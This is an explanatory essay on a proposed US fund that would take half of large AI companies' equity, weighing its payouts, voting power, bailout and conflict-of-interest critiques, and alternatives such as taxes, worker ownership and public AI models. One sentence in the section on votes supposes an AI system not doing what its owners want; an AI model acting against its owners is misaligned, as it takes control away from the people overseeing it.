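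It may also be hard to raise the cash. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion, and some of them still spend more than they earn. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, and there is no other obvious source of money on that scale. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the tax, suggests that the fund could regularly sell some shares without weakening its influence. But if it sold 5 per cent of its shares every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years.

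The payments look small beside what workers could lose. American national income is about $26 trillion a year. If labour's share of it fell by 15 percentage points, roughly as it does in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economists, workers would receive $3.9 trillion a year less than if they had kept their share, or about $11,500 per person. The fund's $350 billion would replace 9 per cent of that loss.

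This comparison understates the fund's likely payout, because AI companies would probably be earning far more by then. But the economy is also about a third larger in the extreme scenario, which makes 15 points worth about $5.2 trillion. If the companies had tripled in value, the fund would pay out $1.05 trillion, or a fifth of the workers' loss. The fund would cover the whole loss only if the companies were worth almost 15 times as much as in June 2026.

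The fund does so badly because AI companies would receive only a small part of the wages that employers stopped paying. Suppose a firm replaces its $100,000-a-year accountant with AI that costs $10,000 a year. If the AI company keeps 23.7 per cent of its revenue as profit, the margin Bernstein and Cummings assumed for Anthropic, it makes $2,370. Sanders's fund would own half of the AI company, so the public's share is $1,185. The $90,000 that the firm saves stays with the firm, in which the fund would own no stake, or goes to its customers through lower prices. Even if the AI cost half the accountant's salary, the public would get less than $6,000.

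She would also receive the same $1,030 as someone whose job was safe. A House proposal from Greg Casar and other lawmakers would target the money better, though it would not give the public any ownership. According to Osmonbekov (2026), it would tax large AI companies on their tokens or revenue, raise the rate automatically if unemployment rose, and spend the money on creating jobs in areas such as construction and child care.

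### Votes at the AI company

People can receive income from an industry without controlling it. Alaskans get a cheque from oil money, but it doesn't entitle them to tell an oil company where to drill. Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as money, and both are among the three reasons for the fund that Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) takes from his writing. The third is compensation, because AI companies trained their models on work that other people produced. (That reason would also justify paying people outside the United States, who would get nothing.)

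The commission could use its votes to prevent some harm. It might stop an AI company from selling software that identifies union supporters, or delay the release of a model that had not finished its safety tests. As a shareholder, it could also sue to enforce Anthropic's legal duty to the people the company affects. But if an AI system didn't do what its owners wanted, the commission would have the same problem as private owners.

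The commission would have much less power over how employers use AI. It could not tell a hospital how many radiologists to keep. An AI company could put conditions in its contracts, but a hospital that disliked them could buy from a rival.

As half-owner of every rival AI company, the commission could demand the same conditions from each, but the Senate bill forbids it to vote in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" how competing companies behave in the market. The ban is meant to prevent a government-run cartel, but it might also prevent the commission from making every AI company refuse to sell software for spotting union supporters, the kind of rule for which a common owner would be most useful. Sanders could fix this by adding an exception for rules that protect workers.

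### A bailout or a power grab?

Evan Blake of the World Socialist Web Site thinks the fund would provide the framework for a future bailout. AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and their share prices may be far too high. Blake argues that a government that owned half the shares would have an "overriding fiscal interest" in supporting those prices, while workers would own and control nothing. He wants workers to take over the companies and run them as public utilities, with a shorter working week, no loss of pay and no jobs lost to AI.

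He wrote this before Sanders released the text, which forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. The government would also pay nothing for its shares, unlike an investor buying into a company that is running out of cash. But Congress could still rescue a company with other money.

Congress might well want to rescue the AI companies. Suppose it had come to rely on the fund for $350 billion a year of health care, and AI shares fell by half. It would have to find another $175 billion a year, cut health care, or try to push the shares back up. Sanders's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government, but the public would bear half of them. Blake is right about the temptation, but wrong to treat a rescue as the purpose of the bill.

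Critics on the right think the bill would give the government too much power. The Washington Examiner titled its article *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objects that the bill would both seize property and create a new system of regulation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments may collect taxes in kind, and point out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But Maryland took a tenth of the shells, not ownership of the oyster companies.

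The bill would give seven people a great deal of power, though "authoritarian" is a strong word for a tax that Congress would have to pass and courts could review. The seven would hold half the votes in the companies whose chatbots many people use for news and advice. No more than four could belong to one party, they would have to publish their votes, and the president could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. This last protection may be weak. Soon after returning to office in 2025, Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board, as the Senate HELP Committee minority staff noted, although the law protected her in much the same way.

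Critics on the right and left agree that government ownership of AI companies would create a conflict of interest. In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns, as Blake does, that the government would have a reason to make sure these companies never failed. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute says the government could not remain neutral as an owner because it also buys from these companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them.

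The same problem could affect voters. Suppose a law made it harder to replace people with AI, and AI shares fell by 10 per cent as a result. Everyone's payment would drop by about $100. AI companies now have to pay for campaigns against laws like this one. With the fund, they could truthfully tell 340 million people that the law would cost each of them money.

### Taxes and smaller stakes

These incentives worry some people who share Bernie Sanders's aims. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier think public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations and permit the exploitation of workers. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they cite Norway, whose fund holds large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener. They say Norway's dependence on oil has held back its action on climate change.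 This criticism is only partly fair, because Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991.

Some would tax AI companies, perhaps through the energy their data centres use, instead of holding their shares in a public fund. A government that depended on this tax would also lose money if the industry shrank, but more gradually. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect for decades to come, so a new rule could reduce the fund's value overnight, whereas tax revenue would fall only as companies used less energy.

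The Trump administration has discussed smaller, voluntary stakes. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 per cent of the company. It noted that officials would then have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. At a valuation of $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or $125 per American.

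Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want such deals as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect the government's stake to come without votes. If so, the government would have a reason to protect the companies' profits but no new power over how they behave. That would be worse for workers than either Sanders's plan or no stake at all.

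### What state owners have done

The American government already owns about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel and is its largest shareholder, according to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. It took the stake in August 2025, while Intel was cutting its workforce by about 15 per cent. The government did not ask for a board seat, and its terms did not require Intel to keep any workers.

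Britain offers a better test because it nationalised a whole industry with the workers' support. The coal mines employed about 700,000 people when they became public property in 1947. By 1970, the publicly owned Coal Board had mechanised coal cutting and closed hundreds of pits, and the mines employed fewer than 300,000. The Board softened the job losses by consulting the union and moving many miners to other pits, but it was losing customers to cheap oil and still needed far fewer miners. In 1984 the miners began a year-long strike against the Board, which they lost.

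China's state-owned firms have generally provided steadier work and better benefits than private ones. But when the government decided they were inefficient, they laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003, by the government's own count. China allows only one trade union federation, which the Communist Party controls, so those workers had no independent union to defend them.

Chinese officials can also direct companies they barely own. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, the maker of TikTok, and got a seat on its board. The government has used such stakes mainly to influence what people can see online. This suggests that a public director can have real influence over a technology company without using that influence to help workers.

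When China has protected workers from software, it has mostly used rules that also apply to private firms. In July 2021 officials told food-delivery platforms to ensure that riders earned at least the minimum wage and not to judge them by the strictest standards their algorithms could set. In a case that the Beijing authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company had acted unlawfully when it dismissed a map-data collector after automating his work with AI. Chinese labour law is enforced unevenly, but neither measure required the government to buy the companies involved.

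These cases could be unusual, and coal mines and state factories were often in trouble whoever owned them. In a broader study in 2010, the economists David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy examined thousands of originally state-owned manufacturers in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, many of which had been privatised. When domestic investors took over, employment and wages changed little on average. If ownership alone determined how firms treat workers, privatisation should have had a much larger effect.

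### Workers as owners

Workers who own their firm have an obvious reason to treat workers well, while a government may have other priorities. In their 2025 report, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff proposed that workers at large corporations elect at least 45 per cent of the board and receive at least 20 per cent of the stock. Unlike the AI fund, these measures would apply to the employers who decide how to use AI.

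On a board of 20, workers would choose nine directors and shareholders 11. The workers' directors would see plans for automation before the company carried them out, but could win a vote only if at least two of the shareholders' directors joined them. German evidence suggests that worker directors have modest effects. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended workers' right to choose a third of the board at some new companies. They reported in 2021 that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, though companies that had them invested more. Most of the companies were small, so giving workers 45 per cent of the seats at a large one might achieve more.

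Volkswagen shows how workers and a public owner can together limit the harm from job cuts. Workers' representatives fill half the seats on its supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony has 20 per cent of the shareholders' votes. In 2024 management wanted to close German factories and cut pay by 10 per cent. After strikes, management and workers agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs by 2030 without compulsory redundancies or immediate closures, and workers gave up some pay in return. Volkswagen also has one of the strongest unions in Germany, so the board seats don't fully explain the outcome.

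Stock would give workers part of what their employer saves by using AI. If the accountant's firm saves $90,000 a year by replacing her and keeps all of it as profit, a 20 per cent stake owned by workers would gain them $18,000 a year, far more than the AI fund would receive. But most of that money would go to her former colleagues, which gives them a reason to approve of her dismissal. Workers who hold a lot of their employer's stock can also lose both their savings and their jobs if the firm fails.

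The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* argues that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them, because compensation can replace their pay but not the identity their work gave them. It is not clear that a dividend from that capital would restore that identity either. Ownership through an employer also excludes people no firm has hired, and young people looking for their first job seem to have lost the most from AI so far.

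In a cooperative, workers own the whole firm. In 2006 John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that Italian cooperatives paid about 14 per cent less than ordinary firms. Wages at the cooperatives rose and fell more, but employment was steadier. This is consistent with the example of the ten accountants who own their firm and take a pay cut instead of dismissing a colleague.

The Senate staff also want a public bank to provide more than $10 billion in loans and other help for workers to buy their employers' businesses. If buying a business costs $100,000 per worker, $10 billion would be enough for 100,000 of the country's more than 160 million workers. The bank could lend the money again as workers repaid it, but cooperatives would remain rare for many years.

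### Public AI

Sanders and Schneier would keep AI companies privately owned and have governments build competing models, which they call an "AI Public Option". Their example is Apertus, a large language model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer powered by renewable energy. They admit that it can't seriously compete with the best commercial models, but they praise its transparency and its respect for copyright. If a public model were good enough, companies would have to match its price and standards to keep their customers.

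A public AI model could weaken the AI oligarchs without requiring the government to own shares in their companies. A translation agency could use the public model instead of paying whatever an AI company demanded, and officials would have no stake in that company's profits.

A publicly owned AI model might make things worse for translators who work for an agency. Suppose AI could do a translator's work for $30 an hour, and she won't work for less than $20. She can keep her job by charging no more than $30. If a public model cuts the cost to $15, the agency will replace her even if she offers to work for $20. The public would own the model, but most of the saving would go to the agency or its customers.

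The government could attach conditions to its model, for example by refusing to serve employers who use it to monitor union activity. An employer who disliked the conditions could use a commercial model or download a Chinese one. To stop that, the government would need a law covering every employer, and it could pass one without owning any AI.
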